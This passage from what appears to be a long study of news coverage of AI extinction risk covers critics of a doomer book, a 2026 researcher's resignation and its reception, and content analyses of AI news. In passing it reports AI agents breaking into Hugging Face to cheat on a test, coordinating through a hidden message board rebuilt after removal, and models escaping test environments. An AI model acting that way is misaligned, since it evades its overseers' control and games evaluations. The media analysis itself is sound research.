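Adam Becker's review in the *Atlantic* was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot unknowingly serves someone else's cause, so the title restates the marketing argument as an insult. Four weeks earlier, the same magazine had called the doomers harder to dismiss. The two writers disagreed about whether to take the same people seriously, which fits the idea that tone depends more on the writer than on the year.

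Academic critics could misstate the book as well. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rightly tested the argument by examining each link in the chain from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. But he attributed to both the book and *AI 2027* the claim that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The book's title is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. *AI 2027* is a scenario, and two of its writers had told Wong by August that they now expected superintelligence later.

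The second event was the Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak, but also Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Associated Press and the *Guardian* both put Harry and Meghan in their headlines, while *Time*'s headline led with the ban and named nobody.

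These reports were neutral in tone, but their choice of names affected how the warning came across. Hawking had been a scientist, while Harry could bring the warning attention but no expertise. Reporters focused on the unlikely mix of signatories, which left less room for the reasons behind the warning. That mix may also have protected the signatories from one kind of mockery, since it is hard to describe Bannon, Rice and a British prince as members of the same cult.

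The label was still in use when Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a copy of an article from the December issue of *MIT Technology Review*, reported that the "doomer crowd" was on the defensive because people were talking about an AI bubble and OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. The disappointment proved premature. In August 2026, *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* (Wong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had begun working towards the Hugging Face break-in in early May by setting up a message board to pass one another instructions, and that they built another after OpenAI removed the first.

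Wong had written in 2023 that the AI apocalypse "remains science fiction". Now he wrote that it was past time to start worrying, and that the danger did not require a sentient machine plotting against humanity. He repeated one argument from the earlier article, that such incidents also advertise how powerful the product is, and added that OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public soon.

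## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the coverage of September 2026

Wong told readers of the *Atlantic* in August 2026 that it was past time to start worrying. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission.

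Six weeks after the letter, the resignation of one Anthropic employee drew far more attention than all those signatures had.

### The thread and the week that followed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text before developers refine its behaviour. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, then worked briefly at Anthropic. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) also quoted his view that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

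In the post behind most of the headlines, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. In a passage that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed at length, he added that executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. Some colleagues confirmed this the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

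Coxon said much less about how AI would kill anyone. In one post, quoted in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026), he predicted systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". These abilities would make a system dangerous if it acted against people, but they don't explain why it would. Hawking had left out the same explanation in 2014.

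Coxon came closer to explaining it in an interview with *Time* the next day. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, put his fear in the headline, and The Bhutanese, a newspaper in Bhutan, reprinted the interview. Coxon said he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, and that no single breakthrough had made him leave. The article cited the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's models had carried out to cheat on a test. The example let readers see how a system might do harm while pursuing a goal nobody meant it to have.

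According to *Time*, the first post had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reported 169 million by the morning of 13 September. Most of the views therefore came in the first two days. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the total includes people who scrolled past and repeat views by the same person. The post had 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views.

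Television and celebrities spread the story further. Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

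Politicians from both American parties responded within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China in AI but called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Peter Doocy had got a laugh in the White House briefing room in March 2023 with a sentence similar to Hubinger's, but none of the politicians Axios quoted treated the subject as comic, though Axios was looking for strong reactions.

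On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the two men's statements and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might need costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety.

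*Time* made the affair a cover story on 15 September. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) promised an account of the industry's "growing alarm" and "the struggle to turn warnings into action". The magazine's June 2023 cover had announced the end of humanity and asked how real the risk was, whereas the 2026 story was about whether anyone would act.

### Jokes and labels in the headlines

Many of the first headlines were neutral reports under the codebook used earlier for the March 2023 headlines, including PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* attributes the frightening words to Hubinger, and the article mentions that Amodei had signed the July letter. The London paper had opened its 2014 report on Hawking with a "robot revolution". Axios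 also attributed the claim in its headline, but its first sentence called the researchers' concerns "chilling", which a coder would mark as alarm because the word is Axios's own.

Other outlets still joked. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026), published by the technology site Gizmodo, called Coxon "an overnight sensation" and noted that his Wikipedia article was created one day after his thread. A coder would mark that headline as ridicule, but the article also reported, in Coxon's favour, that he would not profit if his warnings raised Anthropic's value.

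The Irish trade site TechCentral published MacInnes's article as *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, and joked in the introduction that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed the end times were at hand and differed only over "whose model gets credit". The joke was about the companies, whereas in 2012 the press had mostly laughed at the idea of a machine takeover and at the "boffins" who wanted to study it.

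The technology blog Techdirt labels its stories with joke departments. Moody's (2026) article, published there on 9 September, came "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept", a reference to the argument that believing in God is a prudent bet. Moody treats the summer's incidents as serious, and objects to headlines about AI agents going "rogue" because the word gives software a human character and hides what happened. Slashdot, which has the same custom, used the "reach-for-the-Skynet dept."

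Crowdfund Insider's *Questions Arise About Anthropic Researcher Who Predicts AI Doom* said that the industry's fears recalled the *Terminator* series, "when AI became self-aware". The self-awareness came from the films, since Coxon's argument was about capable systems that people could not control. The older labels also persisted, as in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, published by The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology business. Its introduction describes "shock waves" in the industry, and "doomsayer" seems to be a convenient noun there. Coxon told *Time* that "doomer" was "kind of insane" when the companies' own heads had signed the extinction statement of 2023.

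These examples show that ridicule survived, but not how common it was, because they are only the headlines that were easy to notice.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg began his explanation in Fortune by saying that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. He compared Coxon's thread with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril". The table lists these cases and the July letter, along with the conditions that Lichtenberg, Forlini and paddo thought might matter.

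| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone quit to give the warning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serving staff agreed in public | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Yes, over 1,100 | Yes, including senior staff |
| Public knew that AI agents had escaped a test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority opposed new data centres | No | Just turning | Yes | Yes |
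| Views of the main post | 6.1 million | About 1 million | No figure | 169 million by 13 September |

An insider is a better witness than an outsider to what goes on in a company, and Coxon had an advantage over some earlier insiders. Most of those who had left with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon, as *Time* pointed out, had built the capabilities he now feared. But Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and Hinton was far more eminent than any of them, so an insider's warning was not enough on its own.

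paddo argued that the replies made the difference. After earlier resignations colleagues had mostly kept quiet, but this time Hubinger and others agreed in public, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reproduced it on 10 September, about a quarter of the thread's total at that point. It is hard to tell how much the reply spread the thread, because many people probably saw the reply only after the thread had become famous.

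The second explanation is that there had been a concrete incident. Forlini wrote that the Hugging Face break-in gave people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Reporters used it too. Euronews (2026) introduced the resignation as following "a summer of AI containment failures", and PBS linked its report to another on AI agents hacking systems. Hawking's interviewers in 2014 had no such event to mention. The July letter fits this explanation less well, since it appeared within days of the break-in, with a thousand signatures, and did not cause a comparable stir.

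The third explanation is that people were already angry about data centres and anxious about their jobs. Lichtenberg gave figures only for data centres. Three polling and research organisations found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls both found that at least 71 per cent opposed having one nearby, which made them less welcome than nuclear power plants. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year.

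Such people might be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but the pollsters did not ask about catastrophe. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Data centres were still a separate grievance in November, when voters opposed them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted. The news site Capital B reported that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

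Lichtenberg also offered what he called a less comfortable explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as the hour of a post or the accounts that share it first. It can spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience was no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

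These explanations are compatible, and four warnings are too few to separate them. The incident, the data centres, the public agreement of colleagues and an approaching American election all changed the circumstances between February and September. Comparison with the July letter suggests that the form of the warning also mattered. Many people signed the letter, which asked for tools, while Coxon was one young man who said "kill us all" and had given up a job.

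Lichtenberg treated the views as a measure of opinion when he wrote that "over 100 million accounts on X" were showing that the public was ready to discuss extinction. The figure counted views, not accounts, and people who saw the post may have thought it absurd. Garfinkle wrote that people were "far more afraid" than before, and Forlini that anxiety about AI was at an all-time high, but neither gave a figure. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about AI catastrophe shortly before and shortly after 8 September. No one appears to have published a count of that month's news stories or broadcast mentions, or an analysis of searches. It would be useful to repeat the question Monmouth University asked in 2015 and 2023 about machines threatening the human race's existence.

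### The "stunt" and the publicity firm

Coxon had written "This is not a marketing stunt", but many people thought it was one. Axios explained that most people use AI as a cleverer search engine and find it modestly useful, so when a company that spends hundreds of billions on AI also calls it deadly, they suspect hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

The suspicion that such warnings are marketing fits Coxon poorly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up his equity by leaving before it vested. He also accused Anthropic of recklessness weeks before it filed to go public. The company may still have gained from his warning without his intending it, as the general marketing argument holds, but nobody has measured whether it did.

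A different charge was that campaigners had organised the publicity. Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades to build human-level AI, accepted the story at first. A week later Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, concluded that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt, but that he had belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company and had chosen his timing with its help. If so, Coxon is weaker evidence for *Time*'s suggestion that worry had spread from the safety teams to other staff, because he was already worried when he joined.

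Organised campaigns of this kind existed. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) had reported that groups were recruiting online content creators to spread the warning. It described a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on covering rogue AI. On 16 September the conservative site Townhall published *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026), which accused *Time* of hiding funding ties behind the "anti-AI panic". The article applied Weiss-Blatt's complaint about undisclosed backers to a single cover.

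The most specific allegation came from Pirate Wires, an American site about technology and politics, on 24 September. Its announcement survives in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a copy posted on the conservative forum Free Republic. Pirate Wires said that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation, but that "familiar sources" said DEY., a publicity firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

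The next day RedState, which has the same owner as Townhall, ran the story under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" suggests documents, but the announcement cited unnamed people.

Some of the publicity was certainly planned. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo replied that anyone leaving a company with a message would arrange an embargo with a newspaper, and that Amodei's essay had a coordinated launch too. The founders of Cambridge's centre for existential risk had also planned their publicity in 2012.

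The denial is the damaging part of the allegation. Coxon's most newsworthy claim was about what executives said in private, and readers had to take much of that on trust. If he misled people about who arranged his interviews, readers would have some reason to doubt his account of those conversations. That would not be a reason to doubt Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and had given his own estimate under his name.

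### Attacks on Coxon's record

The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, wrote that Coxon had become a whistleblower "after a very short stint as an entry-level employee" and estimated that he had spent at most five months at Anthropic. Axios, which was more sympathetic, called him "low-level" and said he had worked there for four months. paddo also gave four months, but in the same passage cited a report that he had joined in July, which would make it two, and mentioned critics who said six weeks.

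Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called the description of Coxon as entry-level absurd, because Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus also objected to false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which he thought might come from an inaccurate AI-written profile, and to a thread that presented Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

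Coxon's short stay at Anthropic limits what he could know about the company, but hardly affects what he said about OpenAI. His phrase about three years "at both" companies could easily mislead readers into thinking he had worked at Anthropic for a long time. His role matters at least as much. He trained models and did not study how to control them, so he could speak with authority about how fast they were improving and what colleagues said, but with less about how a superintelligent system would behave.

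### Critics who answered the argument

Marcus defended Coxon as a witness but rejected his forecast. He thought the thread had usefully revealed what people at the two companies believed, and that Hubinger's reply corroborated it. But he argued that people who know how to build AI do not necessarily know how the rest of the world works. He added that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. Since Coxon had not set out his own reasoning, Marcus supposed that it resembled the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose account of the extinction itself he found unconvincing.

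This is a reasonable objection to a date as early as 2030 and to the word "all". It is a weaker objection to AI catastrophe in the wider sense, which does not require everyone to die. Coxon had also written that AI "could" kill everyone, while Marcus denied in his headline that it will. Marcus also said that ten years of "Doomer" talk had mainly made the leading companies richer, with investors adding billions after every warning. This repeats the marketing argument, and he offered no measurement of it either.

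Forlini argued in Fortune that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on, since he had named no dangerous project, published no emails or screenshots, and proposed no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz made a similar complaint about "vagueposting". They were right about the missing documents, and an account of one ignored warning inside a company would have been easier to check than a statement about everyone's private fears. Their criticism was less fair on remedies. Coxon raised the idea of a temporary ban and suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build stronger AI), with international agreements to follow, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

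In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (*Irish Times*, 22 September), Linehan (2026) argued that coverage of the debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Horváthová had found a similar lack of explanation in British newspapers in 2023.

The science writer Philip Ball made the case at greater length in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine *Prospect* on 7 October. He found it odd that a junior researcher repeating familiar claims had set off such a frenzy, and was dismayed that so few journalists asked what the claims rested on. He thought they assumed that people who make a technology must know best. Ball blamed the industry, which he thought had set the terms of the debate for years by promoting a myth of brilliant men who create things no one else can understand. A coder would have to classify the joking headline separately from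 the article, which makes an argument.

Ball was right that Hubinger's personal estimate of 10 per cent deserves questions. It is an opinion, and a presenter who answers it with "Oh my god" does not help viewers judge it. By the time Ball wrote, though, several writers had investigated Coxon's employment, shares and publicist, but had given much less attention to the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is also hard to reconcile with his own examples, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and Hinton left Google to speak freely.

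### October and November

Judging by its views, interest in the thread faded quickly, but the press soon had new events to report. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, urged staff who cared about safety to leave the leading laboratories.

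On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. The report made Coxon's account of private fear look less like one unhappy employee's view. Neither company dismissed the fears. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back, though keeping a model inside the company would not make it safe.

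Without a count of stories, it is impossible to say whether coverage in November was higher or lower than in September. A single burst of coverage that fell back to the old level would fit Hayes's simple account of news after a dramatic event. The later events fit a rise in steps somewhat better, but two months is a short time for telling a lasting rise from a slow decline.

The debate did turn to the cost of acting, as Downs predicted for the third stage. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. David Sacks, who had mocked the "doomer cult" in 2025, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies in September, claiming that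 the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

The resignation and its coverage had led to few laws or institutions by early December. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Axios reported that Sanders had proposed such a ban before Coxon resigned.

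The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement to keep humans in control. The Cabinet committee is the closest example so far of the lasting institutions that Downs expected a burst of public concern to leave behind. Burnham warned of AI improving itself without human direction, which was also Coxon's main fear, but by then Amodei and the signatories of the July letter had also raised it. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

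## What content analyses of AI news have counted

Researchers had published many content analyses of AI news before Jacob Coxon resigned. Most asked whether the press was too friendly or too hostile to AI in general. Horváthová objected in her dissertation that they had not examined existential risk, and she was largely right. The evidence on AI catastrophe usually comes from one small category in a longer list.

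### Before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every article the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000, and paid three online workers to read each paragraph. The workers rated how optimistic it was about AI and ticked which of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed.

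Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became much more common from late 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. One example, from 2009, five years before Hawking's BBC interview, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

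The tripling is based on little data. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers ticked the box. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81 per cent of the flagged paragraphs expressed it. Requiring two votes raised that share to 100 per cent but lowered the share of true cases found to 59 per cent. They chose to accept some false positives, which is reasonable for a rare category, but they reported no such test for loss of control.

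They also defined loss of control by its film versions, "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" (in *Ex Machina*, a robot deceives its way out of captivity). A columnist who ridiculed Skynet could therefore be counted in the same category as one who feared it. Some stories about extinction could be counted elsewhere, because a separate category covered a "singularity" in which machines replace or kill people.

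Fast and Horvitz then trained software on the workers' answers and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Worry about losing control became more common there too, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper, though Reddit users often discuss what newspapers print.

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times*, *USA Today* and *New York Post* from January 2009 to September 2018 for "artificial intelligence". Three graduate students coded a random sample of 399 articles, drawn in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. The paper reports 2,485 articles in total, but the figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals the figure for the *Los Angeles Times*, so they probably counted that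 newspaper twice. Using the lower total, the *New York Times* supplied two-thirds of the articles.

In the sample, 143 articles were mainly about business, 96 about science and technology, and 34, or 8.5 per cent, about threats. The coders rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, ethics and lost jobs, but vague about runaway AI and threats to human existence. Horváthová found the same vagueness in British newspapers in 2023.

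Threats were more common in 2018 than in any earlier year of the sample, but the sample is too small to show much about trends. Judging by the yearly percentages that Chuan and colleagues report, only about ten of the 399 articles date from 2014, the year of Hawking's warning, and about 24 from 2015. An article could also count as a threat story without concerning extinction. Science fiction was a separate topic, with 15 articles, so coders could have classified a story built around the *Terminator* as either science fiction or a threat.

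*An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).

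Twelve per cent is a high figure for one man, and it is the best available measure of how often a famous person who warned about AI appeared in British AI news. But Musk also sold cars with driver-assistance software, and the figure counts articles about Tesla as well as those about his warning of "summoning the demon". It is therefore an upper limit on how often his warnings appeared in these outlets, and the true share may have been far lower.

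Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists had a different impression and complained in private of relentlessly negative coverage "obsessed with 'killer robots.'" He counters with a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues concluded that most of 30 published studies had found largely positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. Obozintsev's small count also found mostly positive stories, even though the Pandora's box frame was one of the two most common. Nielsen co-wrote the Reuters study, so he is not a neutral judge, but the review covers many other people's work.

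Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this complaint in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*. They used the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, and pictures from the film in particular, caused the public's worries about AI. They ran Google's sentiment analysis software, which scores how positive or negative a text's wording is, on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

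That is good evidence against the broad complaint, but it has little bearing on stories about AI catastrophe. If 3 per cent of AI stories were extremely grim and the rest were cheerful reports of new products, the average would still be cheerful. Scoring the text also does not measure how often a Terminator picture ran beside it.

Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman used software to analyze 3,098 articles published over eleven years by four American and British outlets, some of them technology sites. They found that AI news became more critical over time. This trend is not about extinction, because the software searched for surveillance, biased data, cyber-war or cybercrime, and false information. They also found that a few journalists wrote a disproportionate share of the articles. Cade Metz, who later broke the news of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, wrote more than 200, about one in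 fifteen. The tone of coverage may therefore shift when one reporter changes their mind or job.

### After ChatGPT

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count that includes AI catastrophe, and covers January 2022 to October 2024. The team began with 1.2 million links to English-language articles that matched any of 41 AI keywords. They kept the 163,314 links to national news outlets whose political leaning a rating website had assessed, and could download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarised each effect in a sentence and sorted the sentences into categories.

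| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles dealt with existential risk, or about 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded. Even in a period that included the pause letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's essay, most AI stories, and most stories about the harm AI does, did not discuss catastrophe.

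The existential category's fifth place out of six is less informative because Allaham and colleagues started with twelve categories and dropped the six on which the model missed too many cases. The category is also fairly broad, including extinction, AI whose aims conflict with human interests, and loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons.

Among articles about harm, 9.0 per cent in Europe and 6.7 per cent in North America mentioned existential risk, and the share was lowest in Africa. Outlets rated as right-biased mentioned it in 9.1 per cent of such articles and left-biased ones in 6.8 per cent. The most striking figure, 23.1 per cent for right-biased outlets in Australia and its region, probably means very little because it may come from only 13 articles. Three of 13 would give 23.1 per cent, and eight of 13 would give the same outlets' 61.5 per cent for societal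 risks.

The same three researchers also studied six countries over the same period in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used a list of seven risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has no separate category for extinction. Stories about extinction mostly fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also included chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. That category appeared in 20.0 per cent of American articles about harm, but this figure does not measure how many of them concerned catastrophe.

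The examples Allaham and colleagues give from American outlets are more useful than the percentage. Within that category, left-biased outlets wrote about products that did not work properly, such as a ChatGPT without "a real moral compass". Right-biased outlets focused on AI that might cause mass harm or "annihilat[e] humankind". These are examples rather than a count, and only 5.8 per cent of the 7,893 American articles came from right-biased outlets.

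Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI news with other news, which few researchers have done. They took articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify each article's sentiment and its moral, a one-sentence lesson like that of a fable. Of the 12,924 articles, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 came from the same search but were mainly about something else.

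In North America, 33.1 per cent of news articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 per cent in the other three regions. But North American comparison articles on other subjects were negative more often, at 40.8 per cent. Stories with a cautionary moral, about risk, harm or regulation, were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general habit of telling news negatively.

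That conclusion may go slightly too far. An article about a dangerous product is negative because of the danger, so adjusting for sentiment can remove part of a real difference in how much danger journalists see. The comparison articles are also an odd group, since each one contained the term "AI", even if it stood for Air India. Still, someone who reads only American newspapers could easily mistake their generally negative tone for particular alarm about AI.

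Almost all of this research leaves out television and radio, where Doocy's question and Coxon's interviews reached many people. Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* describes an exception, a white paper on British broadcasting. The white paper found that job losses dominated 52 per cent of segments about AI at work, while productivity gains appeared in only 15 per cent. It also found that national television and radio framed AI "as an existential risk or flashpoint", and that commercial talk stations then turned the headlines into phone-ins. It includes advice on communications, so it seems to be meant for people who want better publicity for AI. "Existential risk or flashpoint" also combines two very different things, and the article gives no separate figure for catastrophe.

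### Why the results differ

Studies differ on whether AI news is mostly positive or increasingly critical, and on whether fear of catastrophe is growing or marginal. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of articles. Chuan and colleagues searched for one phrase, Fast and Horvitz added "robot", and the 27-country study used 41 keywords. A search that includes "robot" will find more articles about killer robots, but also more about robot vacuum cleaners.

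Researchers also disagree about what makes an article an AI story. Piper and Pearman started with 48,201 search results and kept only the 18.5 per cent in which AI was a central topic. A joke about Skynet in a film review or a column about politics would usually be excluded at that step. Such jokes may be a large part of the ridicule, so a strict filter can leave much of it out. A loose filter adds thousands of irrelevant articles, which lowers every percentage.

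The choice of outlets matters as much. *New York Times* articles make up most of one American sample, and Piper and Pearman used 12 organisations to cover four regions. Researchers have paid much less attention to tabloids and technology sites, where much of the ridicule in the six cases appeared. A count of *New York Times* articles would miss a change in tone at the *Sun*, Gizmodo or The Register.

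Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from downloading most of the articles they wanted. They obtained 26.2 per cent for the 27 countries and 17.5 per cent for the six. If articles about existential risk were twice as common among the missing ones, their true share of AI news would be about 4.8 per cent instead of 2.8, and if they were half as common, it would be about 1.7 per cent. Both cases are hypothetical, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because free and subscription newspapers have different readers and probably different reporting habits. The researchers acknowledge that their results apply to freely available news.

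Sentiment scores and counts of references to catastrophe can point in opposite directions. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, mainly because they worried that it would magnify social biases. Their sentiment became more negative after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Yet right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk more often in the 27-country study. The periods and outlets differ, but the two results are compatible, because an outlet can dislike AI over bias in hiring software and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

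Two of the researchers on the 27-country study independently sorted 1,060 summaries of harm and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, which is almost perfect agreement. When GPT-4o sorted the same summaries, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged only 0.60 out of 1 across the categories. Many of its choices were defensible alternatives, but Allaham and colleagues judged about one in seven to be wrong. Errors on that scale hardly change the finding that societal risks came first. They could easily change the share of a category at around 7 per cent, so the order of the two categories at 8.3 and 7.2 per cent is uncertain.

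GPT-4o did much better in the six-country study, with an average F1 score of 0.90. That study used seven broad categories, which make stories easier to classify correctly but are also why extinction disappeared from the results. Human coders may also be unreliable on rare topics such as threats. Chuan and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.8 on 40 articles, but an average can hide poor agreement on those topics.

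### Mockery in the counts

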